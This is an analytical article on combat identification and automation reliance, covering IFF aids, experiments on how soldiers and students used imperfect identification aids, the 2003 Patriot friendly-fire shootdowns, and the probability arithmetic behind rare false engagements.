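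American ground forces therefore went into Iraq in 2003 with a much simpler aid, panels of 61 by 76 centimetres covered in a tape that stands out in thermal sights (StrategyPage, 2013). Each panel cost about $250. A tank needed five, for a total of about $1,250, and most other armoured vehicles needed three. StrategyPage claims that the panels prevented a lot of friendly fire in 2003 but gives no count of incidents. It also says that friendly fire was rarer than expected in the following years, which weakened the case for buying anything more elaborate.

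### How many "unknowns" are friends

An "unknown" reply can be strong evidence of an enemy or almost worthless, depending on who else is on the battlefield. Suppose that a friend with a set answers correctly 99% of the time and an enemy never does. Then

share of unknowns who are friends = (0.01 × fitted friends + unfitted friends) ÷ (0.01 × fitted friends + unfitted friends + enemies)

An interrogator that recognizes 99% of fitted friends, used among 50 enemies and 50 fitted friends, reports "unknown" for all the enemies and on average for half a friend. Only 0.5 ÷ 50.5, or 1%, of the unknowns are friends, so a crew that fires on "unknown" will rarely be wrong. If 50 allies without sets then arrive, the unknowns include 50.5 friends and 50 enemies, so about half of them are friends, although a test of the device would still produce 99%.

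| On the battlefield | Enemies reported "unknown" | Friends reported "unknown" | Share of unknowns who are friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 enemies, 50 fitted friends | 50 | 0.5 | 1% |
| The same, plus 5 unfitted allies | 50 | 5.5 | 10% |
| The same, plus 50 unfitted allies | 50 | 50.5 | 50% |
| 5 enemies, 50 fitted friends | 5 | 0.5 | 9% |

The last row shows that the share also rises when enemies become scarce, even if every friend has a set. The "friend" reply, by contrast, is always right under these assumptions, whatever the mix, because enemies never produce it. A crew can therefore have excellent reasons to trust the device when it reports "friend", and carry that trust over to "unknown", where it may not be justified.

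Civilians make this worse because they have no transponders. The crew may also not know that the mix has changed, for instance when an allied column enters its sector.

### Twelve soldiers on a rifle range

Kogler tested how soldiers would use an interrogator that often failed to get an answer. In October and November 2002, twelve military police soldiers fired live ammunition at pop-up targets at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland. The targets stood 75 to 200 metres away and stayed up for three or four seconds, or until hit. Each round of firing included five friendly targets in the Army's standard camouflage and ten enemy targets in a striped pattern from the Vietnam era.

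The soldiers wore goggles that let through 75%, 10% or 2% of the light, with 2% approximating dusk. They fired in each pair without an aid, with an aid that Kogler called 100% reliable, and with one that he called 60% reliable. When a soldier pressed a switch on the rifle, the aid played either "friend" three times or "unknown" through a headset.

The 60% applied only to friends. The aid gave "friend" for three of the five friends and "unknown" for the other two and for all ten enemies. If "unknown" counts as correct for an enemy, 13 of its 15 replies (87%) were correct. Kogler told the soldiers the reliability level before each round and ordered them to shoot every enemy on sight while hitting as few friends and non-combatants as possible.

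The table totals his results for each soldier. Each cell is out of 60 friendly targets in the first three rows and 180 in the last row.

| Light through the goggles | Friends shot, no aid | Friends shot, aid answering for 60% of friends | Friends shot, aid answering for 100% of friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20 | 9 | 0 |
| 10% | 22 | 12 | 0 |
| 2% | 41 | 17 | 0 |
| All goggles | 83 | 38 | 0 |

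An aid that identified every friend eliminated friendly fire, and one that missed two friends in five cut it by more than half. Follow-up tests of the weaker aid found a significant reduction only with the darkest goggles, which is unsurprising because there were only twelve soldiers and they differed greatly. With the clearest goggles and no aid, one soldier shot all five friends and another shot none. In 6 of the 36 comparisons of the same soldier in the same goggles, the soldier shot more friends with the weaker aid than with no aid, though usually only one more.

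The soldiers missed between 9% and 13% of the enemies with or without the aid, and the differences were not significant. Their first shots at enemies came after 3.3 seconds with the aid and 3.4 seconds without it. Kogler had expected the aid to slow them down, because questioning a target took 1.9 seconds on average, and he concluded that the reply made the remaining decision quicker. This finding is limited because the targets appeared only briefly, so a soldier who took much longer to fire would have been counted as missing an enemy. Kogler acknowledged that questioning a target might also have taken longer with a device that had to be aimed more carefully, rather than one worked by pressing a switch.

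Kogler attributed the friendly fire that remained with the weaker aid to misuse. In his account, soldiers who could not see well relied on the aid and shot friends for whom it returned "unknown". The soldiers' own reports partly support him. After each round, they estimated how much they had relied on their eyes and how much on the aid. With the weaker aid, they put their reliance on their eyes at about 58% in the clearest goggles and 23% in the darkest.

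In his data, no soldier shot more than two friends in any round with the weaker aid, and exactly two friends in each of those rounds did not answer. With the perfect aid, nobody shot any friends. It is therefore reasonable to assume that the soldiers held fire whenever they heard "friend", and that all 38 friends they shot had come up as "unknown". In total, 72 friends came up as "unknown", 24 for each pair of goggles.

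| Light through the goggles | Friends shot without an aid | "Unknown" friends shot with the weaker aid |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 33% | 38% |
| 10% | 37% | 50% |
| 2% | 68% | 71% |
| All goggles | 46% | 53% |

On this reading, the aid protected the three friends who answered and left the other two in about as much danger as before. With so few soldiers, the increase from 46% to 53% is weak evidence of a real change. Even if the change is real, it need not be misuse. For a soldier who knew the mix of targets, the chance of facing an enemy was 67% before asking and 83% (10 in 12) after hearing "unknown", so he had good reason to be somewhat readier to fire.

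The favourable result also depends on the ratio of friends to enemies. With ten friends and two enemies, the same aid would have given "unknown" for four friends and both enemies, so most of the unknowns would have been friends. Kogler did not vary the ratio, so the experiment does not show whether soldiers would have noticed the change and become more careful.

### Students and a contrast detector

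Before Kogler's experiment, psychologists working with the Army Research Laboratory had studied the same question with students. *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (Dzindolet, 2001) reports an experiment in which 91 students looked at 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, Oklahoma. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) adds that about half the slides contained a camouflaged soldier, who was easy to find in some and hard in others. Each slide appeared for about three-quarters of a second.

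The students with an aid then saw the output of a "contrast detector", which the experimenters described as a computer routine that looked for contrasts suggesting a human being. It displayed either the word "present" with a red circle or "absent" with a green one. The detector was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the group, and the students knew how accurate theirs was. They could take as long as they wanted to give their own answer and rate their confidence. The experimenters told them that both kinds of error were equally serious.

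Despite the title, this aid resembled automatic target recognition more than an interrogator. Either of its answers could be wrong, whereas an interrogator's "friend" is almost always right. It also detected people without identifying their side. The results are therefore evidence about how people combine their own judgement with an imperfect label, and apply only indirectly to the vehicle and soldier systems.

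The researchers analyzed slides on which the aid was wrong separately from those on which it was right. They counted errors that agreed with the aid as misuse and errors that went against its correct advice as disuse. The probability of error was .27 for misuse and .13 for disuse, a statistically significant difference, and misuse was more likely regardless of the aid's reliability.

The researchers calculated these probabilities from the students' confidence ratings, not by counting wrong answers. They used a standard curve from signal detection theory that plots correct detections against false alarms as the criterion varies. Each probability is one minus the area under this curve, which is the chance that a student would rate a slide without a soldier as more likely to contain one than a slide with a soldier. That chance was 27% when the aid was wrong about both slides and 13% when it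 was right about both.

Dzindolet and colleagues attributed the result to automation bias. They argued that the label saves the student the effort of working out an answer from a brief glimpse, so the student gives it too much weight or, in the extreme case, simply adopts it. They cited an earlier study by Layton, Smith and McCoy, in which many pilots given a poor flight plan by an automated aid explored fewer alternatives than pilots given no plan.

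They also drew two other explanations from the psychologists Mosier and Skitka. A person may defer to the computer as an expert, or may make less effort because the computer seems to share the responsibility. All three explanations would lead to errors in the same places, so the slide experiment cannot distinguish between them.

### Refusing a better aid

Dzindolet and colleagues also describe a related series of experiments from 1999. Students saw the same kind of slide but received the aid's answer only after giving their own and rating their confidence. After 200 slides, the experimenters told some of them how many errors they and the aid had made. The experimenters then offered 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer on ten random slides, and the students chose whether their own answers or the aid's would determine the payment.

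Even among those who had learned that the aid was far superior, 81% chose their own answers. In another 1999 study, Moes and colleagues found that 67% of students ignored an aid even though they had just learned that it had made half as many errors as they had over 200 trials.

This is stronger evidence of disuse than the .13 from the slide experiment, because the choice had a right answer. But the stakes were small. A student who had made 40 errors in 200 slides, when the aid had made 20, would lose 50 cents on average by choosing to rely on himself. Some students may have accepted that loss in order to be paid for their own work. Of the reasons that students gave in writing, 23% amounted to trusting the aid less than themselves, so most of the refusals had other motives.

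The order of events may explain why the same kind of task produced over-reliance in one case and refusal in the other. A student who sees the aid's verdict before answering can stop searching his partial memory of the picture if the verdict is "absent", or decide that a shadow was a soldier if it is "present". A student who answers first has already done the work himself, so he compares the verdict with his own answer and may well assume the aid is wrong when they differ. By the time he chooses whose answers to be paid for, he has judged 200 slides without the aid's help.

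The experiments differed in more than order, which seriously weakens the comparison. The first group answered on every slide and could combine the aid's output with what they had seen. The later students made one choice for ten slides and could not do this. They also had money at stake and had received scores for themselves and the aid. To isolate the effect of order, an experimenter would have to randomly assign participants to see the aid's output before or after their first answer, let everyone revise, and score both groups the same way. Dzindolet and colleagues called their evidence for automation bias indirect.

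The vehicle interrogator resembles the first arrangement, since it replies as soon as the gunner measures the range. Asking him to decide before he hears the reply might make him look more carefully at the target, but it would take longer and, if gunners behave like the students, could make him more likely to dismiss a correct "friend" reply. These experiments did not test this trade-off.

*A Framework of Automation Use* proposes that people decide whether to use an aid by comparing its apparent reliability with their own, and that fatigue, other tasks, rewards and the effort of using the aid also influence the decision. This would explain why Kogler's soldiers relied more on the aid when dark goggles worsened their eyesight, even though the aid was no better than in daylight.

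Other evidence suggests that people don't keep this comparison up to date. Dzindolet and colleagues describe experiments in which Lee and Moray had people run a simulated orange juice plant for two hours a day over three days. Each of the plant's three subsystems could run automatically or by hand, and one failed from time to time. Participants seldom switched between automatic and manual control within a session, even after a failure. Some generally preferred automation, while others preferred manual control. If soldiers have similar habits, one might misuse an aid while another disuses it in the same battle.

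Making the aid more accurate does not necessarily solve the problem. According to the same report, Sorkin and Woods showed mathematically in 1985 that the response criterion that maximizes an aid's own score may not give the best results for the aid and its user together. Choosing the criterion by testing the aid alone can therefore worsen the user's performance.

### Whether the gap proves misuse

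The difference between .27 and .13 does not prove that people trusted the detector too much, because someone who uses an imperfect aid sensibly will also make more errors when it is wrong. If people made equally many errors whether the aid was right or wrong, it would have no influence on them and they would gain nothing from having it.

An ideal student shows how large the gap can be without any misuse. Suppose that he is right 80% of the time without an aid, that half the slides contain a soldier, and that his impressions follow two bell curves of equal width. His sensitivity, d′, is then 1.68. Before answering "present", he should demand more evidence when the aid's verdict is "absent" and less when it is "present". If the aid is right with probability r, and its errors are independent of his, the best size for this shift in his criterion is

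shift = ln(r ÷ (1 − r)) ÷ d′

For an aid that is right 75% of the time, the shift is ln 3 ÷ 1.68, or 0.65 standard deviations. The table gives the error rates of a student who makes this shift perfectly.

| Aid right | His errors when the aid is wrong | His errors when the aid is right | His errors overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | – | – | 20% |
| 60% | 27% | 14% | 19% |
| 75% | 43% | 7% | 16% |
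| 90% | 68% | 2% | 8% |

With the best aid, the student errs on 68% of the slides where the aid is wrong and 2% of those where it is right. No other strategy would give him fewer errors, and he makes less than half as many as he would alone, but he looks extremely gullible by the slide experiment's definition of misuse.

The published figures closely match the 60% row only by coincidence, since they come from confidence ratings and combine three levels of reliability. On the same curve-based measure, the ideal student would score .20 and .06 with the 60% aid and .39 and .02 with the 75% aid. The published gap of .14 is no wider than the ideal student's gap with the 60% aid. That gap alone doesn't show whether the real students relied on the better aids too little or too much. If they were about as good as the ideal student at finding soldiers, they may have relied on them too little, but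 if they were much better, the same gap could mean that they relied on them too much.

Comparing the gap at different levels of reliability is more informative. For the ideal student, it widens steeply as the aid improves, because better advice deserves more weight. Kogler, summarizing the slide experiment, wrote that the students were not especially sensitive to the aid's reliability. If they gave a 60% aid about as much weight as a 90% aid, they were relying too much on the weak one (misuse), too little on the strong one (disuse), or both. Dzindolet and colleagues noted that the students were told the aid's reliability only early on, and suggested that continual information about it might have made a difference.

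Another sign of misuse would be a person doing worse with an aid than without it, as long as the aid is better than chance and takes no extra time. The user could have ignored the label, so a real loss would mean that he gave it the wrong weight. Kogler's soldiers as a group showed no such loss, since they shot fewer friends with the weaker aid than without it in all three pairs of goggles. But this test detects only misuse bad enough to cancel the aid's whole benefit. To detect smaller errors, researchers would have to measure how far each label shifts a person's criterion and compare that with the ideal shift, so later studies used response bias to measure reliance.

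## 2003: The Patriot shootdowns in Iraq

About 60 Patriot batteries took part in the American-led invasion of Iraq in March 2003. According to a task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, their job was to shoot down tactical ballistic missiles, and they had no assigned role against aircraft. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions. In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews were ordered to hold fire against aircraft and shot down no friendly ones. In 2003 they shot down two, killing three airmen, after the Patriot system labelled both aircraft as missiles.

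A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a truck-mounted control station where two soldiers sit side by side. According to MIT Technology Review, the station displays the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen. The soldiers therefore see a track's label at once but have to call up the speed and other data behind it. A battery normally exchanges data with its battalion's command post, the Information and Coordination Central, which combines reports from several batteries.

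### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force (RAF) Tornado that was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, killing its pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the findings of the RAF's Board of Inquiry. The Board had the wreckage, the aircraft's data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses, so its account is the best public evidence on any of the 2003 incidents.

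Ground crew had tested the Tornado's Mode 4 transponder before the flight and found it working. On the way back from Iraq, the navigator checked that the IFF switches were set correctly. The pilot was following the published speeds and heights for returning aircraft and had just begun to descend.

The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their radar picked up the Tornado. As it descended, its flight path met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the screen displayed it as one heading straight for the battery. The Tornado did not reply to an IFF query, and the crew fired. The Board estimated that the crew had about one minute to decide.

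The software had worked as programmed. The Tornado met its criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which were very broad because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide. The Board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The lack of an IFF reply was one of the characteristics the system used to identify hostile missiles, so a soldier who took the missile symbol and the missing reply as two separate warnings would have been counting the missing reply twice.

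The Board concluded that the transponder had a fault the crew did not know about, most likely a type of power failure that the cockpit warning did not cover. It rejected the idea that the navigator had switched it off. The Board found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any IFF query during the mission, although a missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft had logged no fault.

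The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq, and the Board counted this as a contributory factor. But the codes would have helped only if Mode 1 still worked after the power failure, and the British summary does not establish that it did.

The crew had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The Board thought that a wider view of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognize the track as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

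The rules of engagement allowed the battery to shoot in self-defence, and the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. But if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

Accounts differ on how long the crew had. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a US Army Research Laboratory report on the Army's programme for fitting equipment to soldiers, gives less than 10 seconds. Hawley mentions the figure in passing, in a sentence about engaging ballistic missiles, and does not explain why it differs from the Board's figure of one minute. The Board's figure is more credible because its job was to reconstruct this incident. The difference matters because a radio call to the neighbouring battery might be possible in a minute but not in 10 seconds.

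The two governments also emphasized different causes. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. The British Board also listed as contributory factors the Patriot's classification criteria, rules of engagement, firing doctrine, training and IFF procedures, the battery's isolation, and the planning of aircraft routes. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

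McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, a master's thesis at MIT, examined the same incident using a method for identifying which controls should have prevented an accident at each level of command. His facts come from the British and Defense Science Board summaries, so his agreement with them is not independent confirmation. He adds an account of how the failures were connected. The missing data link left the battery without outside identification, and it probably also explains why nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes. One delayed shipment could therefore have disabled two safeguards that seemed separate.

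McCarthy argues that headquarters, which knew the battery was working without a data link, could have sent narrower missile criteria by voice for the crew to enter by hand. He also asks why no controller noticed during the mission that the Tornado was not answering queries, which the British summary does not explain. Even a more thorough ground check might have missed some errors, because the people who load IFF codes would presumably test them against the same list.

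### The F-16

On 24 March, about 30 miles south of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. According to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*, a Central Command spokesman said the pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar but hurt nobody. A day earlier, a Patriot crew that believed it was stopping an anti-radiation missile had killed two airmen.

The Defense Science Board's summary says that the pilot's side believed the battery was an enemy missile system. It does not say how the Patriot's computers had labelled the F-16, whether the aircraft had answered an IFF query or how long the pilot had to decide. Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, suggested in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that the pilot probably knew a missile radar was tracking him but may not have known whose it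 was. He thought the pilot had been right to fire. A pilot who waited to be certain risked being shot down, so his default was also to shoot.

StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) claims that the Patriot crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire, leaving the radar and launcher on automatic, and that the software apparently recognized the F-16's IFF. If so, the aid may have prevented a second shot, but StrategyPage gives no source. An official quoted in Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003) attributed the lack of casualties simply to the radar's distance from the main battery.

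Patriot radars also locked on to other aircraft whose pilots did not fire. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes the historian Benjamin Lambeth, who wrote that more than a few aircrews had to manoeuvre hard, drop chaff (strips that confuse radar) and call an AWACS radar aircraft to get a Patriot to break its lock. His account suggests that the two shootdowns were the worst outcomes of a fairly common problem. In these cases, a radio call to the AWACS was the backup way to identify the aircraft.

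### The F/A-18

According to UPI (2003), Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, had written home that avoiding Patriots was one of his main concerns. Shortly after midnight on 2 April, he was flying back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk* from a mission near Karbala when two Patriot missiles destroyed his F/A-18 and killed him.

According to Central Command's summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion's command post, which designated the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front also identified a missile and decided that it was the target. With each report, the operators became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

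It is less clear who decided to fire. The Washington Post says the command post ordered the launch of two missiles. According to the summary quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the command post ordered the battery "to launch status", two missiles were then launched, and the soldiers had violated the procedures for obtaining that status. The summary's wording leaves open whether anyone gave a separate order to fire.

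Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, supports this reading. Riggs, a Texas television reporter, had travelled with the battalion involved but left before the shootdown, so he relied on unnamed Army sources for his account of it. They told him that an officer in the command post ordered Echo Battery to bring its launchers up to "operate", which led to an automatic launch. If they were right, the default had changed from holding fire to firing, so ordering the battery to get ready was enough to cause a launch.

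According to the same sources, the crew saw the symbol for a ballistic missile with a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on Echo Battery's position. They could have pressed one more tab to see whether the object was flying as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft, but the Patriots launched before anyone could check. The crew therefore had only seconds, though no source gives an exact figure. White's father told reporters that his son had less than 10 seconds after he saw the launch. The Washington Post, NBC News and Riggs do not say whether anyone sent White's aircraft an IFF query or what reply came back.

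About 100 miles to the south, Alpha Battery saw the label on White's companion aircraft change from "unknown" to ballistic missile. Riggs's sources said Alpha's officers had orders to launch but waited to examine the flight data, and did not fire. Alpha was farther to the rear and had more time. The next day, Echo's screen showed 15 ballistic missiles at once while its link to the command post was down. The crew had authority to shoot but no longer trusted the system, and held fire.

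All of this is less well documented than the Tornado case. None of the battalion's data recorders was working, so investigators could not compare what the crew believed with what the sensors had measured, as they could after *Vincennes*. Riggs's sources were also wrong or confused about the Tornado. His article says in one place that it was labeled a cruise missile and in another that it was labeled a ballistic missile, but the Board of Inquiry established that it was labeled an anti-radiation missile. His account of the launch order is more believable because it fits the wording NBC News quotes.

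### Why the computers saw a missile

No public account has made clear why the F/A-18 was falsely labelled. Central Command's summary did not explain it, according to The Washington Post. Riggs saw false missile tracks in Kuwait before the invasion. Once, a contractor from Raytheon, the Patriot's manufacturer, burst into the operations centre shouting "Don't shoot!", and soldiers told Riggs that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. He cites an internal Army report which said that a battery in Jordan had also seen false tracks, but that nobody had warned the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

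In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, Postol hypothesized that two similar radars tracking one target in the same operating mode can create a false missile track. This would explain why false tracks appeared in Kuwait, where many Patriots operated close together, even though soldiers said they had never seen them before.

A shared fault would also make a second battery's agreement weak evidence of a real missile. Suppose, hypothetically, that a second battery confirms 95% of the real missiles reported by a first. If it wrongly confirms only 1% of the first battery's false tracks, its agreement multiplies the odds of a real missile by 95. If a shared fault makes it confirm 90% of the false tracks, the odds rise by a factor of only about 1.06. The operators near Karbala faced the same problem, because they treated several reports from the same type of radar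 running the same type of software as independent evidence.

### The Defense Science Board's three shortfalls

From August 2003 to June 2004, the Defense Science Board's task force studied the war. Its full report is classified. In the public summary, the task force acknowledged that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of the incidents, but it identified three shortfalls.

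One problem was identification friend or foe (IFF). Mode 4 had "performed very poorly", which didn't surprise the task force because training exercises had shown the same thing many times. It was puzzled that nobody had found enough support for a lasting repair. The summary gives no failure rate, but even a low one would have mattered. If Mode 4 had failed on just 1% of the coalition's 41,000 flights, 410 friendly flights would have given no valid reply, compared with nine enemy missiles. About 98% of the objects without a valid reply would have been friendly. The task force wanted a repair and additional protection, such as safe corridors for returning aircraft.

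Patriot batteries also lacked a shared air picture. The task force found that Patriot, AWACS and the Navy's Aegis ships had neither the links to exchange data routinely nor the ability to match tracks from different sensors, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Commanders tended to assume that the systems did both.

This describes the Tornado battery well, but in the F/A-18 case the batteries were connected to each other and to a command post, and the error spread through those connections. A link would have protected White only if it had supplied a different kind of evidence, such as an AWACS crew's record of where his flight had come from. Connecting more Patriots to each other could have made the operators more confident without making them more accurate.

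The task force also criticized the Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software. The operating protocol was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack but not a month in which nine missiles arrived amid tens of thousands of friendly flights. The task force recommended more operator involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training.

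Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills needed to maintain situation awareness had "atrophied", according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). An officer with this background might be well drilled in engaging missiles but have little practice in questioning whether an object was one.

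### Rare errors and many exposures

US Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18% were fratricides. With so few engagements, this percentage is imprecise, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%.

False engagements were extremely rare relative to the number of friendly aircraft the Patriots could have fired at, although the 18% figure suggests a very inaccurate system. The coalition flew 41,000 sorties (single flights by one aircraft) and deployed about 60 Patriot batteries. If every battery had seen every sortie once, there would have been about 2.46 million sightings. Many batteries were too far away to see a given flight, but a battery could see the same aircraft several times. The task force said only that possible sightings were "in the millions".

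Assume 2 million sightings of friendly aircraft, and let p be the chance that any one of them leads to a false engagement. Then

expected shootdowns = 2,000,000 × p

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^2,000,000

Even if a system correctly held fire in 99.9999% of its sightings of friendly aircraft, two million sightings would produce an expected two shootdowns and an 86% chance of at least one.

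Nine real missiles were engaged, so the share of engagements that are correct is

9 ÷ (9 + expected shootdowns)

For this share to reach 99%, the expected number of shootdowns must fall to about 0.09, which requires a rate of about one false engagement in 22 million sightings.

| False engagements per sighting | Expected shootdowns | Chance of at least one | Share of engagements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
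| 1 in 100,000 | 20 | over 99.9% | 31% |
| 1 in 1 million | 2 | 86% | 82% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.2 | 18% | 98% |
| 1 in 22 million | 0.09 | 9% | 99% |

The 18% figure depends as much on how many missiles Iraq fired as on how well the Patriot performed. If Iraq had fired 198 missiles at defended areas, and the Patriots had engaged them all and made the same two mistakes, 99% of the engagements would have been correct, but the two aircraft would still have been lost. The task force put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at 4,000 to one, though 41,000 flights divided by nine missiles is closer to 4,600 to one. Both ratios are far above 100 to one, at which most of the "enemy" labels from a fairly accurate aid are wrong.

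The calculation wrongly treats sightings as independent. An aircraft with a dead transponder is at risk from every battery it passes, so errors tend to cluster. If false engagements always came in pairs, an expected total of two would mean one expected pair, and the chance of at least one pair would be 63%. The rate of one in a million is also a rough estimate, because two shootdowns in 2 million sightings are statistically compatible with true rates from about one in 8 million to one in 280,000.

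No exercise could prove that a system met the standard of one in 22 million. To be 95% confident, testers would need about 66 million independent sightings without a single false engagement, more than 25 times the highest estimate for the whole war. A more practical approach is to combine safeguards that fail independently. If the existing safeguards let through one false engagement in a million sightings, a further check by the crew would have to catch about 95% of those errors to reach one in 22 million. The crew could do this only by using evidence that had not already caused the computer's error.

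### The case for automatic operation

The task force called the Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success". The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The task force conservatively counted eight engagements as successes because enough other sensors had observed them, and it judged the ninth a probable success. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

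The task force admitted that the missiles were relatively slow and, unlike the Iraqi Scuds of 1991, did not break up in flight. But their range was short, and the coalition wanted Patriots to hit them at high altitude in case they carried chemical warheads. Press counts at the time used different categories. NBC News reported that Central Command officials said Patriots had downed at least 10 of 17 missiles fired at Kuwait. That count does not match the task force's nine, and it shows that "all nine" does not mean every missile Iraq launched.

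A missed missile could have killed far more people than the two shootdowns did. Army commanders credited the first interception with protecting 4,000 soldiers and 100 helicopters at one assembly area, according to Riggs. Intelligence briefings had predicted attacks with chemical warheads near Karbala, and the crews could not know that Iraq would not use them. A rule that made crews slower to fire might have saved the three airmen but exposed thousands of soldiers to missile attack.

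In the Gulf War, a software error had caused the opposite failure, in which a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia did not track and intercept an enemy Scud. The error made the battery's tracking calculation less accurate the longer the system ran, according to a 1992 report by congressional auditors quoted in an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database.

The designers had planned for many missiles arriving together, when two soldiers could not examine each track in turn. The load in 2003 was light, with about one engagement every three days. But a crew might still have had only seconds to decide once a missile was on its way, so the low number of missiles does not by itself show that people could have done the computer's job. The nine successes also do not show that full automation was necessary, because nobody ran a comparable battery with more human control.

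### Which causes belong to automation

Some causes of the shootdowns would have remained even if soldiers had classified every track by hand. In the Tornado case, these included the broken transponder, the missing communications equipment, the unloaded Mode 1 codes, and a return route that ignored the positions of Patriot batteries. The Board of Inquiry also criticized that route. In the F/A-18 case, people failed to pass on the warning from Jordan.

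The broad missile criteria and the false ballistic track were problems with the automation. So was the launch near Karbala, if putting the launchers on "operate" did lead to firing without a further human decision. The automated system also displayed a label first and the evidence for it only on request, which matters most when time is short.

Training lies between the two groups. People chose to teach crews to trust the system, but that instruction makes sense only for a system that does most of the work. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley and his colleagues to explain the crews' "lack of vigilance" and "absolute trust in automation". The team read the classified inquiries, interviewed staff and watched crews train.

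Hawley traces the problem to the system's designers, who automated what they could and left the rest to the operators. Little explicit work went into establishing what those tasks were or whether people could do them. Operational tests then showed that the Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Software upgrades did not fully fix this, and the findings did not make it into the crews' training. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for the errors but never tested the assumption. Crews practised fixed drills, and units often put inexperienced soldiers in key positions. The Army's board of inquiry concluded that the crews' training was far too limited for such a lethal system.

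This explanation is plausible, and the known misclassifications in tests are strong evidence that the fault did not begin with the crews. Hawley's evidence about what the operators were thinking is weaker, because Vane had already named excessive trust as the problem and the investigators did not compare the crews who fired with crews who had correctly held fire. Hawley describes the outcome as automation bias, but the crew that shot down the Tornado did send an IFF query and, without a data link, could seek little other evidence. Echo Battery's crew had useful data on another tab but, by Riggs's account, no time to read it.

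Alpha Battery is the closest comparison. Its crew belonged to the same Army, had the same kind of equipment and saw the same false label, but had longer to decide and checked the data. This suggests that lack of time mattered at least as much as trust. However, this is a single case reported by unnamed sources, and the crew's character or luck may also have contributed. Trust could still have mattered in the other cases, since a crew taught to engage early will use less of the time it has.

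The Army later revised the Patriot's software to correct many of the problems from 2003. Hawley reports that fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent" in the revised version's operational test, although the crews' poor preparation made it hard to tell how much of this the software caused. He and others later studied how to train Patriot crews to supervise an automatic system, and compared them with the crews of Aegis ships.

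## 2004–2017: Telling soldiers how reliable the aid is

The Patriot crews' training had left out the system's known errors. A Canadian research project studied whether soldiers on foot use an identification aid more sensibly when they know how often it is wrong. Defence R&D Canada, the defence ministry's research agency, ran the project from Toronto with a University of Toronto team under Greg Jamieson. Its manager, Bryant (2009), reports in *Combat Identification (15au)* that it spent about 385,000 Canadian dollars over three years.

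The aid was a rifle-mounted interrogator that returns "friend" or "unknown", like the one Kogler simulated. To test whether people relied on it correctly, the Toronto team needed a measure of reliance, which Bryant writes that previous studies had not clearly defined. The earlier slide experiments had counted errors that agreed with the aid, but even an ideal user makes many of those, so the team measured the response criterion instead.

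### How readily to shoot at an "unknown"

When a soldier uses the aid to query a distant figure and it returns "unknown", he can still see the figure. How much weight he should give to what he sees depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely that sight is if the figure is an enemy than if it is a friend. For example, if half of enemies and a fifth of friends carry a certain type of rifle, seeing that rifle has a likelihood ratio of 2.5.

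If he shoots, his expected loss is the probability that the figure is a friend times the cost of shooting a friend. If he holds fire, it is the probability that the figure is an enemy times the cost of sparing an enemy. By Bayes' rule, his view multiplies the odds of an enemy by its likelihood ratio. He should therefore shoot when the likelihood ratio is above

threshold = (probability of friend ÷ probability of enemy) × (cost of shooting a friend ÷ cost of sparing an enemy)

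where the two probabilities are those after the reply but before he weighs what he sees.

If 80% of "unknown" replies come from enemies, the first ratio is 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. If shooting a friend and sparing an enemy are equally bad, the threshold is also 0.25, so the soldier should shoot even when the figure's appearance is up to four times as likely for a friend as for an enemy. If shooting a friend is ten times worse, the threshold rises to 2.5, and the rifle in the example would barely justify shooting.

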